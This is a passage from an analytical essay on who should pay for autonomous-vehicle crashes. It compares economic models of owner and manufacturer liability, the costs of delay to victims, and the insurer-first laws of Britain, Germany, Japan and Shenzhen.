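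Polinsky and Shavell's original argument also applies less to the pedestrian than to the owner with the broken wrist. They wrote about harm to a company's customers, who can refuse to buy a dangerous product. They thought the case for liability was stronger when a company injures strangers. A pedestrian didn't choose the car, and buyers may care less about her safety than their own.

### *Benavides* and the Uber settlement

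*Benavides* supports the prediction of long delays, but only for the part of the plaintiffs' compensation that depended on proving a defect. The jury reached its verdict more than six years after the 2019 crash, and Tesla's appeal was still pending in late 2026. The plaintiffs had settled with the driver before the trial, so they could receive some money without waiting for the case against Tesla to end.

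Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg on March 18, 2018, and the company settled with her husband and daughter within two weeks. Neither side disclosed the terms. The criminal case lasted until 2023, when the car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment.

The two crashes differ in ways that have little to do with how hard it is to judge software. Uber owned the car, had developed its driving system and employed the operator, so Herzberg's family did not have to wait while an owner, an insurer and a manufacturer blamed one another. The operator's inattention exposed Uber to an ordinary negligence claim whether or not the software was defective. Uber had halted its road tests and had good reason to avoid a trial. Tesla, by contrast, could blame its customer, and a loss would affect its defense of other Autopilot cases.

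The speed of the Uber settlement is therefore weak evidence of which liability rule pays victims fastest, because Uber might have paid just as quickly under negligence, product liability or strict owner liability.

Settlement amounts are also hard to interpret, even when the parties publish them, because a low figure can reflect either a doubtful claim or a defendant who can't pay more. A victim with $500,000 in damages might settle for $250,000 because she had only a 50% chance of proving a defect. She might also settle for that amount because the owner, though strictly liable for the full $500,000, had a $250,000 policy and no other money.

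Trials are also unrepresentative, because a case usually reaches a jury when the two sides disagree about its likely outcome or one of them wants a precedent. Nearly all claims end before trial, so the public record consists mostly of settlements with undisclosed terms and a few unusual verdicts.

### How waiting weakens an injured person's position

An injured person often can't work but still has to pay rent and medical bills while the case continues. Polinsky and Shavell note that victims usually can't borrow easily against a future award, and that courts don't always add interest for the time before judgment. Texas adds this interest in injury cases, though not on future losses such as later medical care. Even when interest is added, it comes with the verdict, too late to help victims pay their bills during the case.

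In an example from Goldberg and Zipursky, a man named Jones breaks his shoulder when his car's brakes fail and has $70,000 in losses that insurance does not cover. In one version, he wins $100,000 after three years. His lawyer takes $33,000 and his insurer reclaims $20,000, which leaves him $47,000. In another version, he quickly settles for $60,000 and keeps $30,000.

Delay removes most of the verdict's advantage over the early settlement. Goldberg and Zipursky treat Jones's $70,000 loss as equivalent to $92,000 three years later, which implies interest of about 9.5% a year. At that rate, the $47,000 from a verdict is worth about $36,000 on the day of the early settlement, only $6,000 more than the settlement. Jones could also lose at trial, and if his chance of winning is below about 84%, he does better on average by settling for 60% of his loss.

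The same calculation shows why a victim who is short of money accepts less. If she has a chance *p* of winning an award *J* after *t* years, and borrows at an annual rate *r*, the lowest offer worth taking is roughly

*p* × *J* / (1 + *r*)^*t*.

Suppose the pedestrian has a 60% chance of winning $500,000 from the manufacturer in two and a half years. If she can borrow at 5%, she should refuse any settlement below about $266,000, but if she has to live on credit at 20%, she should accept about $190,000. The manufacturer saves about $76,000 because she can't afford to wait, even though the evidence and the law are the same in both cases. Prejudgment interest would narrow the gap, while any fear of ending up with nothing would make her accept even less.

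The manufacturer does not share the victim's pressure to settle quickly. It can invest the money until it has to pay, and one lost case among hundreds will not ruin it. A second defendant can prolong the victim's wait if each defendant waits for the other to pay.

If the owner's insurer promptly paid the pedestrian $300,000, she could cover her bills and turn down a poor offer for the remaining $200,000. She could do this only if the insurer didn't make her give up her claim against the manufacturer in exchange for the payment.

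## What economic theory says about who should pay

A liability rule affects how many people get hurt as well as how long they wait for compensation. It can change how much owners will pay for a safer car, how well they maintain it and how far they have it drive. Economists compare liability rules mainly by these effects, and some of their work supports making owners pay. The case for doing so depends on whether owners can afford the damages and how much they control the risk.

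### The case for charging an owner who can pay

Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, asked who should pay when someone using a product injures another person. Guns were their main example, but they also had in mind a car that hits a pedestrian. In their model, many manufacturers compete, buyers can see how safe each product is, and the courts cost nothing to use. Applied to cars, the model has five parts:

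- *x* is what the manufacturer spends on safety for each car.
- *y* is what the owner spends on precautions, in money or effort.
- π(*x*, *y*) is the probability that the car injures someone. It falls when either *x* or *y* rises, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before.
- *d* is the damage if there is a crash.
- *w* is what the owner has available to pay for it.

Leaving aside production costs that have nothing to do with safety, each car costs society

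*x* + *y* + π(*x*, *y*) × *d*.

In the best outcome, the manufacturer and owner choose the *x* and *y* that minimize this sum, and people buy a car only if it is worth at least that much to them.

Hay and Spier's Proposition 1 is that owner liability alone achieves this when owners can pay damages in full (*w* ≥ *d*). The owner pays *x* through the price of the car, spends *y* on precautions and expects to pay π(*x*, *y*) × *d* in damages, which adds up to the whole cost to society. The owner will therefore take any precaution that saves more than it costs and pay extra for a safety feature that is worth its price, so a manufacturer that leaves out such a feature will lose customers to one that includes it.

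This is a better argument for owner liability than the one from reliability, because it holds even if the cars are dangerous and their manufacturers could have prevented the crashes. Manufacturers would still have a reason to improve their cars, since their customers would be paying for the crashes.

### When the owner can pay only part of the damages

Suppose a crash causes $1 million in damage, but the owner can pay only $100,000. A $500 safety feature would cut the probability of a crash over the car's life from 0.002 to 0.001. Expected damage would fall from $2,000 to $1,000, so society would gain $1,000 for $500. But the owner's expected bill would fall only from $200 to $100. The owner won't pay $500 to save $100, so manufacturers will leave the feature out.

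Hay and Spier propose residual manufacturer liability, under which the owner pays the smaller of *d* and *w* and the manufacturer pays only the damages that the owner cannot. Here the owner would pay $100,000 and the manufacturer $900,000. The manufacturer would recover its expected payments through the price of the car.

| Rule and car | Added to the price | Owner's expected damages | Owner's total |
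|---|---|---|---|
| Owner liability, no feature | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| Owner liability, with feature | $500 | $100 | $600 |
| Residual liability, no feature | $1,800 | $200 | $2,000 |
| Residual liability, with feature | $1,400 | $100 | $1,500 |

Under owner liability, the feature makes the car $400 more expensive to own. Under residual liability, the manufacturer and owner together save the full $1,000, so the feature makes the car $500 cheaper to own and manufacturers will include it.

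The residual rule also corrects the number of cars sold. Under owner liability, someone who values the car at only $300 more than its basic price will buy it, even though its crashes cost $2,000 on average. Most of that cost falls on victims who never receive payment. Under residual liability, the same person would face the full cost and would not buy the car.

Proposition 2 is that residual manufacturer liability is the best strict liability rule when all owners have the same limited assets. Owners still aren't careful enough under this rule, since an owner with $100,000 can't lose more than that. But they would be even less careful under a rule that charged them less.

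Unlike ordinary product liability, the residual rule does not require proof of a defect. In the Austin example, if the owner had nothing beyond the $300,000 policy, the manufacturer would owe the pedestrian the remaining $200,000 even if its software had performed as well as any available system could have.

### What compulsory insurance changes

Liability insurance increases *w*, because the victim can collect from the policy as well as from the owner. In the example, an owner whose premium fully reflects the risk saves 0.001 × *w* by buying the safety feature, so the feature is worth paying $500 for only if *w* is more than $500,000. An owner with the $30,000 Texas minimum and no other money would save $30. With $750,000 of cover, the lowest minimum in the state rules for autonomous vehicles, the owner would save $750 and so will buy the feature.

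The owner gets that saving only if the insurer charges less for cars with the feature. Hay and Spier thought that compulsory insurance would not, by itself, give manufacturers enough incentive to make safer products. Their concern is justified if an insurer charges the same premium for every model. Premiums set by model would give manufacturers that incentive, but US insurers are still waiting for reliable loss figures, so it is probably weak in 2026.

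Compulsory insurance also reduces what the manufacturer owes under the residual rule. Adding the feature saves the manufacturer $900 per car when the owner can pay $100,000, but only $250 when the owner's policy pays $750,000. If buyers and insurers can't tell which cars have the feature, the manufacturer can't charge more for it and will leave it out. A legislature that combined residual liability with high compulsory cover would therefore rely on insurers to recognize and reward safer cars.

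### Whether autonomous vehicles fit the model

Hay and Spier assumed that buyers can tell how safe a product is before buying it. Someone shopping for an autonomous car can look up a fleet's crash rate, if the company publishes one, but can't easily learn how well the car detects a cyclist at dusk. The manufacturer may also change the software a month later. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which is about insurance for advanced AI, explains that companies tend to take less care when customers know less about a product's safety. Liability then has more potential to improve safety, although the evidence that it does so is mixed.

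If buyers and insurers know nothing about the feature in the example, even an owner who can pay the full $1 million will not get it, because a manufacturer that added it would spend $500 and could not charge more for the car. But a manufacturer that had to pay the $1 million would save $1,000 by adding it. The case for owner liability therefore requires owners with enough money and either informed buyers or informed insurers.

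The market for private autonomous cars is also far less competitive than the market in the model. Hay and Spier noted that where competition is weak, residual liability would still change prices, but might not do so efficiently. A company with few rivals already charges more than its costs, so too few people buy its cars, and passing on liability costs would reduce sales further.

A Cybercab differs most from the products Hay and Spier considered in how little its owner can do to prevent crashes. Hay and Spier made owners pay first because they assumed that manufacturers cannot observe or control how customers use a product after the sale, but Tesla keeps extensive control over a Cybercab.

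If *y* has almost no effect on crashes, it no longer matters in the model who pays first. Let *D* be the damages that the owner pays and *M* the damages that the manufacturer pays. In a competitive market, the price of the car includes *x* and the manufacturer's expected liability, so the owner's total cost is

*x* + π × *M* + π × *D* = *x* + π × (*M* + *D*).

Shifting $1 of liability from the manufacturer to the owner lowers the car's price by exactly as much as it raises the damages the owner expects to pay. As long as the two parties' payments add up to the full damage, the total cost, the manufacturer's safety spending and the number of cars sold all stay the same. Full manufacturer liability does as well as residual liability, or as owner liability backed by full insurance with accurate premiums.

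The choice then depends on the cost of disputes. Hay and Spier left legal costs out of their model, but they warned that adding manufacturer liability is worthwhile in practice only if the benefit exceeds the cost of the extra litigation. The same test applies to a rule that makes owners pay first and then lets their insurers sue manufacturers.

Suppose half of all crashes lead to a recourse claim, and each claim costs the two companies $200,000 in total. That averages $100,000 per crash, or $100 per car when the crash probability is 0.001. Let *f* be the share of crashes that owners would prevent by being more careful because they are liable. The expected damage is $1,000 per car, so their extra care is worth the cost of recourse only if

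$1,000 × *f* > $100 × (1 − *f*),

which means that *f* must be more than about 9%. The real threshold would be higher, because taking care also costs owners time and money. Negligence law already gives them a reason to maintain their cars, so strict liability would have to prevent another 9% of crashes on top of that. This seems unlikely for a household that cannot drive its own car, but more plausible for a fleet operator.

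### Owners who differ in risk or wealth

Residual manufacturer liability can work badly when the manufacturer can't tell much riskier customers from the rest. In Hay and Spier's example, a product costs $10 to make. Of its buyers, 99% cause no harm and value it at $12.99, while 1% cause $300 of harm each and value it at $310.01. None of them can pay for the harm. Each buyer values the product at more than it costs society, so everyone should have it.

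If only consumers are liable, the price is $10 and everyone buys. Under residual liability, the manufacturer expects to pay an average of $3 per customer and has to charge $13. The 99% of consumers who cause no harm won't pay that, so they leave the market. The remaining customers all cause harm, so the price rises to $310.

This happens because the harmful buyers are less sensitive to price. If they were more sensitive, a higher price would drive out mainly harmful buyers, and residual liability would do better than consumer liability.

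This problem is smaller for autonomous cars than for guns, because cars that run the same software should drive much the same way, whoever owns them. Owners still differ in how far they travel and on which roads, so a retired couple who rarely go out could end up subsidizing a neighbor whose car runs all night. But the manufacturer knows where each car goes, and it could avoid the subsidy by charging by the mile, with higher rates on dangerous roads.

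Differences in wealth cause another problem. Suppose some owners have no money and others can pay the full $1 million. Under residual liability, the manufacturer must charge a buyer with no money $1,500 above the basic price, which covers the $500 feature and the $1,000 it expects to pay for that buyer's crashes. A rich buyer who paid the same price would pay for crashes twice, once in the price of the car and again after causing a crash. The manufacturer would sell to rich buyers for $500 above the basic price, but buyers with no money would then pretend to be rich.

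In Hay and Spier's model, manufacturers put extra safety equipment in the rich buyers' cars until those cars also cost $1,500 more than the basic price, so buyers with no money gain nothing by pretending to be rich. But rich buyers then get $1,000 of additional equipment that isn't worth its cost. Hay and Spier concluded that residual liability is better than owner liability when enough owners cannot pay, and worse when most can.

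Compulsory insurance reduces this problem by narrowing the differences in how much owners can pay. A manufacturer could also ask for proof of insurance and charge less to buyers with higher coverage limits.

### When two autonomous cars collide

In Hay and Spier's analysis, the victims do not use the product that injures them. In a collision between two autonomous cars, each owner may both cause harm and suffer it. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (a 2019 working paper, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 2020), Shavell argued that this makes ordinary strict liability almost useless for reducing such crashes. He assumed that every car is autonomous and that every crash involves two cars.

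In his example, two cars collide and each owner loses $25,000, so the crash costs society $50,000. Without liability, each owner bears their own loss. Under strict owner liability, each pays the other $25,000, so each still bears a $25,000 loss. Strict manufacturer liability gives the same result, because competing manufacturers recover what they pay by charging customers for each mile they travel.

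Shavell proposed that the owner or manufacturer pay the damages to the state. Owners would then receive nothing for their own losses, so each would bear the full $50,000.

| Rule | Damages an owner pays, directly or through a mileage fee | Own loss without compensation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Strict owner liability | $25,000 | $0 | $25,000 |
| Strict manufacturer liability | $25,000 | $0 | $25,000 |
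| Strict liability to the state | $25,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |

The difference affects what people buy and how far they travel. Suppose a $1,000 improvement to one car would prevent an average of 0.025 crashes, saving society $1,250. An owner who bears only half the cost of each crash would save $625 and would refuse to pay for the improvement. Suppose also that another 1,000 miles of travel would cause 0.015 crashes, costing society $750 but the owner only $375. The owner would then make some trips that are not worth their full cost. Shavell chose numbers that make crashes far more common than they really are, but the owner's share would still be half with realistic numbers.

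Under fault-based liability in Shavell's model, manufacturers must compensate the people in other cars only if their own cars are not safe enough. They will therefore make the cars safe enough and owe nothing, but their customers will then pay no mileage fee and will travel too much. Courts would also have to know what "safe enough" means for every part of the car, including, in one of Shavell's examples, whether sensors should be able to detect black ice. A manufacturer that has to pay for every crash on ice has a reason to work on such a sensor even if no court would call its absence a defect.

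How a manufacturer charges for liability also affects how much owners travel. Shavell showed that adding the cost to the purchase price is worse than charging by the mile, because an owner who has already paid has no reason to travel less. A flat monthly fee like the Cybercab's $299 subscription has the same weakness. Insurers could also charge strictly liable owners by the mile, so either manufacturer or owner liability can discourage unnecessary trips.

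### How far Shavell's proposal reaches

If the manufacturer pays the state, victims get nothing from that payment. Shavell replied to this objection that people can insure themselves against injury and property damage, and that such insurance compensates them more cheaply than lawsuits do. That may be true for a dented car, but Goldberg and Zipursky point out that many victims' insurance leaves large losses uncovered, which is a serious problem for someone who can't work for a year.

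Drivers would also want to hide crashes, since the two owners in the example could save a combined $50,000 by not reporting theirs. Shavell thought this would make the rule unworkable in many other settings but not for autonomous cars, because they record their own crashes and the state could require companies to report them.

He also assumes that the two cars have different owners who make separate decisions. If one fleet operator owns both cars, it already bears the whole $50,000 loss. Charging it another $50,000 would lead it to spend too much on safety and run too few trips. Even without common ownership, the problem shrinks when one manufacturer makes most of the cars, because better software then protects its customers on both sides of a collision.

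Most importantly for the Austin crash, Shavell's finding that strict liability changes nothing does not apply to pedestrians. A pedestrian who suffers $500,000 of harm may cause almost none to the car that hits her. Without liability, the car's owner and manufacturer bear almost none of her loss, while strict liability makes one of them bear all of it. Shavell accepted that ordinary strict liability, with a defense if the victim was careless, may work tolerably well in such cases. Payment to the state is therefore mainly a proposal for collisions between cars, and its full benefit would arrive only when nearly all cars are autonomous, which he expected to take decades.

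### While people are still driving

Di, Chen and Talley (2020), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, modeled roads that autonomous cars share with human drivers. A lawmaker first decides how much care to expect from cars and from people. One manufacturer then chooses how good its sensors will be, and human drivers decide how carefully to drive around its cars. When an autonomous car and a human driver collide, the manufacturer's share of the loss is

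(*S*<sub>A</sub> / *c*<sub>A</sub>) / (*S*<sub>A</sub> / *c*<sub>A</sub> + *S*<sub>H</sub> / *c*<sub>H</sub>),

where *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>H</sub> are the care that the car and the human take, and *S*<sub>A</sub> and *S*<sub>H</sub> are the standards the lawmaker sets for them. If both standards are the same and the car is twice as careful as the human, the manufacturer pays one third. If the lawmaker then doubles the standard for the car, the manufacturer pays half.

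In one set of simulations, human drivers took less care around autonomous cars than around each other, because they relied on the autonomous cars to avoid a crash. Total crashes still fell as autonomous cars became more common. But when the manufacturer put much more weight on saving money on sensors, its cars became less careful than human drivers. Crashes then rose with the share of autonomous cars until that share reached about 40% of traffic.

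The best rule also changed as autonomous cars became more common. The lawmaker did best by holding human drivers to the higher standard until autonomous cars made up about half of traffic, and by holding autonomous cars to it after that. Di and colleagues chose their cost and crash functions partly to make sure that the model had a single solution, so the exact percentages are not forecasts.

The simulations suggest that a rule can make manufacturers pay too much as well as too little. If the manufacturer pays almost regardless of what the other driver does, people have less reason to drive carefully around its cars. This is a reason to let manufacturers pay less when another driver was careless, whichever rule applies between manufacturer and owner. The model has no separate owner of the autonomous car, so it cannot show whether the manufacturer or the owner should pay.

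*Autonomous vehicles policy and safety investment* (Dawid, Di and colleagues, 2024) models consumers who choose between an autonomous car and an ordinary one. The manufacturer pays a share of the damage its cars cause and consumers bear the rest, so buyers consider expected liability along with price and safety. In the model, a safer autonomous car may also avoid some crashes that a human driver would otherwise have caused. Such improvements make competitors' cars safer to drive too, but the manufacturer can't charge those drivers for the benefit. It may therefore invest too little in them, even if it pays for every crash its own cars cause.

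### Effects on price and adoption

Sellwood predicted that strict owner liability would discourage buyers, and Bertolini and Riccaboni (2020) reached a similar conclusion about existing European law. They modeled collisions between two ordinary cars, two autonomous cars, and one of each. They expected responsibility to become so hard to sort out that owners would usually pay under the strict rules many countries already apply to them, and that this would slow early adoption.

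In Hay and Spier's model, the choice between owner and manufacturer liability does not affect adoption if owners can pay damages in full and prices adjust. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which models companies that supply AI to other businesses, includes a similar case in which making the supplier liable raises its fees but does not change any company's safety investment or profits. In other cases, making the supplier liable can increase or reduce safety investment.

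Owner liability is more likely to reduce sales if buyers fear a large bill more than they dislike a slightly higher price. A household may accept another $50 on a monthly subscription but be put off by the risk of owing $200,000 more than its policy covers. Insurance with a high limit would remove most of that fear if insurers offered it at a reasonable price.

Heavy manufacturer liability can slow adoption as well. Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020), in *Smart Products*, modeled a single company that decides how much to invest in safety, when to launch an autonomous car and what to charge for it, and fitted the model to the US car market. Making the company strictly liable for part of the damage produced safer cars in the long run but reduced early safety investment and slowed adoption. Negligence-based liability increased early investment without making the cars less safe later.

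In an earlier version of the model, Dawid and Muehlheusser found that the company would give up developing the car if its share of liability were high enough. Direct safety regulation did better than a high level of strict liability because it made the cars safer in the short and medium term. Both results come from a market with one company, which has no competitor to overtake it if it delays. They are a reason to be cautious about making manufacturers pay for everything while the technology is new, but they don't show that owners should pay instead.

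## Laws under which the owner's insurer pays first

The nearest real tests of how often insurers would sue manufacturers, which economic models cannot show, are in Britain, Germany, Japan and the Chinese city of Shenzhen. Under all four laws, compensation comes first from the owner's side, and whoever paid can then claim from the manufacturer. These claims could lead to the chain of disputes that McLachlan and colleagues predicted. The laws also allow the vehicle's insurer to pay the victim before anyone settles whether the manufacturer was responsible, which is known as insurer-first payment.

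### When a British insurer must pay

Britain has the most direct of these laws. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer is liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim does not have to prove a defect or carelessness. The law firm Clyde & Co calls this "quasi-strict" liability in *Automated Vehicles on UK Roads* (2025).

The victim has to show her losses, that the car was on a government list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves, that it was driving itself at the time, and that it at least partly caused the accident. A car is driving itself only if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it, which rules out driver assistance.

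If the Austin crash happened in Britain, the insurer would owe the pedestrian her whole $500,000, because compulsory motor insurance there has a limit for property damage but none for injuries. She would not have to seek the last $200,000 from the owner or the manufacturer.

The insurer would also have to pay for the owner's broken wrist, since the Act protects insured people as well as strangers. In Texas he would need his own claim against the manufacturer. The main exception is for a person in charge who caused the accident solely by carelessly letting the car start driving itself when that was inappropriate. Someone who switched on a motorway system in a village street might lose compensation this way.

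If the victim was partly to blame, a court reduces the award under the ordinary rules on contributory negligence. Those rules compare one person's fault with another's, so the Act requires courts to treat the car's behavior as if it were the insurer's fault. If the pedestrian was looking at her phone and a court found her 20% responsible, her award would fall by 20%, to $400,000. The court would need evidence of what the car did, but not of why its software did it.

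### Altered and outdated software

A British insurer can use policy terms to avoid this liability in only two situations, both involving software. The first is a software alteration that the policy prohibits and that an insured person made or knew about. The second is a failure to install an update that the insured person knew, or should have known, was safety-critical, meaning that the car would be unsafe to use without it.

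Neither exception affects a stranger's claim. In the Austin example, a British insurer would still have to pay the pedestrian despite the missing update. If the policy allowed it, the insurer could then recover the money from the owner and refuse to pay for his wrist injury. To do either, the insurer would have to show that the accident was a direct result of the failure to install the update. The owner might reply that the car was safe without the update, or that nobody had told him it was critical.

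This coverage dispute would not delay payment to the pedestrian, but it could delay payment to the owner and cost him far more than a premium surcharge. The long-standing American policies would probably cover an owner who forgot an update, but under a British policy he could owe his insurer $500,000.

### Recovering the money in Britain

The insurer can claim from anyone else who was liable to the victim, but only after a judgment, an arbitration award or an enforceable agreement has fixed what the insurer owes her. Any dispute about the software can therefore start after her claim has ended. The insurer keeps its claim if it settles with her, whereas in Texas a settlement can destroy it.

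The manufacturer owes the insurer only what it would have owed the victim. If a car with no defect slides on black ice, the manufacturer owes nothing and the insurer bears the whole cost. If there is a defect, the insurer still has to prove it under ordinary product liability or negligence law.

The Act also stops an insurer from profiting by settling cheaply. If the pedestrian accepts $400,000 and the insurer later recovers $450,000 from the manufacturer, the insurer must pass the extra $50,000 to her. Together, the insurer and the pedestrian cannot recover more from the manufacturer than it owed her.

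The Act does not help the insurer get evidence. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills pointed out in *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* that the Act has no rules on recording or accessing crash data. The government apparently did not want to take a position that international rules might later contradict.

### What is in force in Britain

The 2018 liability rules took effect in Great Britain on April 21, 2021, according to the legal scholar Goudkamp. But the government's list of self-driving vehicles was still empty in 2025, so the rules could not yet apply to any car.

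The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is meant to replace the list with a system of authorization. Each authorized car would have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company generally responsible for keeping the car safe and within the law. The government would have to set rules designed to ensure that this company was competent and financially sound. The victim would still claim from the insurer first, but the insurer would have an identifiable company to investigate, probably one that could afford to pay.

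The 2024 Act would also simplify the test for whether a car was driving itself. The car would meet the test if it was moving with an authorized feature engaged, and the authorization would specify when a feature counts as engaged. Another amendment would make the insurer liable only if an insured person was using the car, so the victim of a crash involving a borrower without cover might need to rely on other parts of British motor insurance law.

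None of these changes had taken effect by June 11, 2026. Most of the Act's provisions on permits for driverless passenger services took effect on May 15, 2026. But a permit does not put a vehicle on the 2018 list, so the government would have to list a robotaxi separately before its insurer became liable under the 2018 rules. Simmons & Simmons report that restrictions on marketing cars as self-driving begin on January 7, 2027 (*Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, 2026), and they expect more regulations during 2026 and 2027 (*Liability to Licensing*).

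Waymo announced the start of autonomous driving in London on April 14, 2026, with a human on board (Insurance Times, 2026). If that person has to monitor the car, it isn't driving itself within the meaning of the 2018 Act, so a crash would not trigger the insurer's special liability.

### Germany's liable keeper

Germany's *Road Traffic Act* makes a vehicle's keeper strictly liable for death, injury or property damage that occurs during the car's operation. The keeper is the person who runs the car for their own purposes and decides how to use it, usually the owner. The statute dates from 1909, according to Magnus (2020).

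The pedestrian would have to prove that the operation of the car injured her, and how much she lost. The keeper could avoid liability only by proving force majeure, which German courts interpret narrowly. The pedestrian's own carelessness would reduce the award, though. She would also have to notify the keeper within two months of learning about the damage and who was liable, unless the keeper already knew of the accident or she had a good excuse.

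In Germany, the keeper is liable whether a person or the software was driving. The victim of a crash with a car like Tensor's could therefore claim from the keeper without establishing who was in control. In Britain, the insurer would owe the victim nothing if a human was driving carefully, so it might have a reason to contest who was in control.

When German lawmakers adapted the statute for automated cars in 2017, they kept the driver and the registered owner primarily liable and did not create a new way to claim directly against the manufacturer, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. *Reasonable, Adequate and Efficient Allocation of Liability Costs for Automated Vehicles* (2018) also describes the change as mostly preserving the existing system. The driver can avoid liability by showing that he or she was not at fault.

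The main change to liability was to the caps on compensation. The 2017 amendment doubled them for automated driving, according to CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*.

| Cap per accident under German strict liability | Ordinary driving | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Death and injury | €5 million | €10 million |
| Property damage | €1 million | €2 million |

If several people's losses exceed the cap, they share it in proportion to their losses. Suppose a driverless car hits a group of people whose injuries come to €12.5 million. Each would receive 80% of their damages from the keeper under strict liability. To recover the remaining €2.5 million, they would have to prove that the keeper was negligent or the car defective. The higher cap makes sense for a driverless car because the victims have no careless driver to sue for uncapped damages.

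### Payment and recourse in Germany

German insurance law lets the victim claim directly from the keeper's compulsory insurer. The insurer generally has to pay her even if the keeper broke the terms of the policy, but it can then seek repayment from him. As in Britain, this keeps most coverage disputes from delaying her payment. The keeper cannot claim against himself, however, so if he is injured he would need other insurance or a claim against the manufacturer.

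After paying, the insurer can take over the keeper's rights against the manufacturer, but it must prove a defect. The EU Product Liability Directive should make a defect easier to prove for newer cars.

When two cars collide, the victim's own claim can depend on whether one of the cars was defective. Each keeper's share of liability depends on the circumstances, especially how much each car contributed to the damage. A keeper can avoid liability by proving that the accident was unavoidable, but not if the cause was a defect in the car or a malfunction of its equipment. If a driverless car swerved into a van, the car's insurer might argue that the swerve was unavoidable. The van's owner might then need the car's records to show a malfunction, before either insurer had paid.

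Germany requires some of those records. According to the law firm Ashurst, automated cars there must store data when the system prompts the driver to retake control. Authorities can obtain the data to determine legal claims, and third parties can receive it in depersonalized form. These records could help establish who was driving, but not why the software failed to recognize a pedestrian, which an insurer needs to know for recourse.

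### Japan's operator

Japanese law charges the "operator", the person who puts a car into use for their own benefit. Courts look for someone who controls the car's use and gains from it, which normally means the owner or a transport company. Japan's transport ministry, 国土交通省, in *自動運転における損害賠償責任に関する研究会 報告書* (2018), describes the result as strict liability in practice. The operator must pay for a death or injury unless the operator proves all of the following:

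- The operator and any driver took proper care.
- The victim, or someone else other than the driver, was at fault.
- The car had no structural defect or malfunction.

The last condition means that an owner must pay the victim even if the manufacturer caused the crash. An owner whose car slid on black ice would also usually have to pay, because nobody else was at fault. The victim only has to prove her losses and that the car's operation injured her. The rule does not cover property damage, so the owner of a wrecked van would have to bring an ordinary claim.

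The victim can claim directly from the compulsory insurer. That insurance pays up to ¥30 million for a death and ¥40 million for the most severe disabilities, and most owners buy voluntary cover for larger claims. A dispute over a serious injury could therefore delay payment of the amount above the compulsory limit. The compulsory scheme does not cover the owner's own injuries, because the law protects only "other" people. According to the ministry, about 90% of people with voluntary car insurance had cover for their own injuries.

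The ministry thought the owner would usually not be liable as the operator if a hacker took control of the car over the internet, just as a careful owner is not liable after a thief crashes a stolen car. A government compensation program would pay the victim instead. If a defect had let the hacker in, the government could then claim from the manufacturer. An owner who had neglected security updates might still have to pay.

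### Why Japan kept recourse

In 2018 the ministry's expert panel considered whether manufacturers should pay more. It rejected strict liability for the company supplying the driving system, partly because such liability might burden manufacturers indefinitely after a sale. It also considered making manufacturers contribute in advance to compulsory insurance premiums.

Supporters of advance contributions argued that separate recourse lawsuits would cost too much to be practical. Suppose crashes cost $600 a year per car for a certain model, and the driving system is responsible for 60% of that. For each car, the manufacturer could pay $360 a year into the insurance system and the owner $240, without litigating individual crashes. A manufacturer with a safer model would pay less.

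The panel doubted that anyone could calculate a fair split. Manufacturers already buy product liability insurance, so they might pay twice for the same risk. Because compulsory insurance has limits, insurers would still need recourse for larger claims. The panel preferred to keep the operator liable and find ways to make recourse work. Its ideas included crash recorders that insurers could read with commercially available equipment, and procedures for insurers and manufacturers to analyze crashes together.

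The ministry kept this approach for robotaxis in *ロボットタクシー導入等に向けた自動運転における自賠法上の損害賠償責任に関する検討会 報告書* (2025). The transport company, not the passenger, is the operator, even if the passenger can press a button to request a stop. A contractor that runs the service for the company is usually not an operator either, so an injured person has one obvious company to claim from. The transport company is also responsible for supervising the contractor's software updates and repairs.

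The ministry did not settle how the law should treat household-owned Level 4 cars, because none were on Japanese roads in April 2025. For Level 5 cars, the 2018 panel noted that it may be hard to say that someone who only enters a destination controls the car. One view in the panel was that the owner should remain liable anyway.

### Shenzhen's rule

Shenzhen's amended rule, published by the city government (深圳市人民政府, 2026), took effect on July 1, 2026. It makes the owner or manager of a highly or fully automated car pay for a crash that happens while the system is driving, but only if responsibility lies with that car's side, so liability isn't strict. If a defect caused the harm, the owner or manager can then claim from the manufacturer or seller.

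The 2022 version of *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on the Administration of Intelligent Connected Vehicles*, translated by the city's justice bureau (深圳市司法局, 2024), made owners and managers liable only when a fully automated car had no driver. Highly automated cars needed a human driver, who was liable. The 2026 version generally lets them run without one and makes the owner or manager liable instead. In a conditionally automated car, which still needs a driver ready to take over, the driver remains liable even while the system is on.

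The victim may therefore have to wait while the parties and the police work out which side was responsible. Chinese law reduces that risk in two ways. National traffic law requires the compulsory insurer to pay first, up to a fairly low limit, and Shenzhen requires owners to buy third-party liability insurance before they can register an automated car.

The city has unusually detailed rules on evidence. A car must store its position, operating status, driving mode and video from at least the 90 seconds before a crash or malfunction, and this data can be important in deciding responsibility. But the data need only be kept for 30 days, so an insurer that settles with the victim before asking for it could find that it has been deleted. A 2026 national draft might eventually change the local rule.

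### Where each system can still cause delay

| System | Who pays first | What an injured pedestrian must prove | What can delay payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The vehicle's insurer | A listed car, driving itself, caused the accident | Who was driving, causation, her own fault |
| Germany | The keeper's insurer | The car's operation injured her | Her own fault, losses above the cap |
| Japan | The operator's insurer | The car's operation injured her | A defense by the operator, losses above the compulsory limit |
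| Shenzhen | The owner's or manager's insurer | The car's side was responsible | Deciding which side was responsible |

In all four systems the victim also has to prove her losses, and whoever pays her can still pursue the manufacturer over a defect. But she can be paid before anyone argues about the defect. McLachlan and colleagues' warning that victims might wait many years is therefore a weak objection to these laws, except for losses above a limit. Their prediction of more lawsuits is harder to test.

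### What ordinary cars show about recourse

Too few driverless cars have operated under these laws to show how often insurers will sue manufacturers. Britain had not begun authorizing them by June 2026. Japan's first Level 4 service began in Eiheiji in May 2023, and two years later buses and similar services were still the main use of Level 4 vehicles in Japan. A few claims from such services would be little guide to disputes between households, insurers and carmakers.

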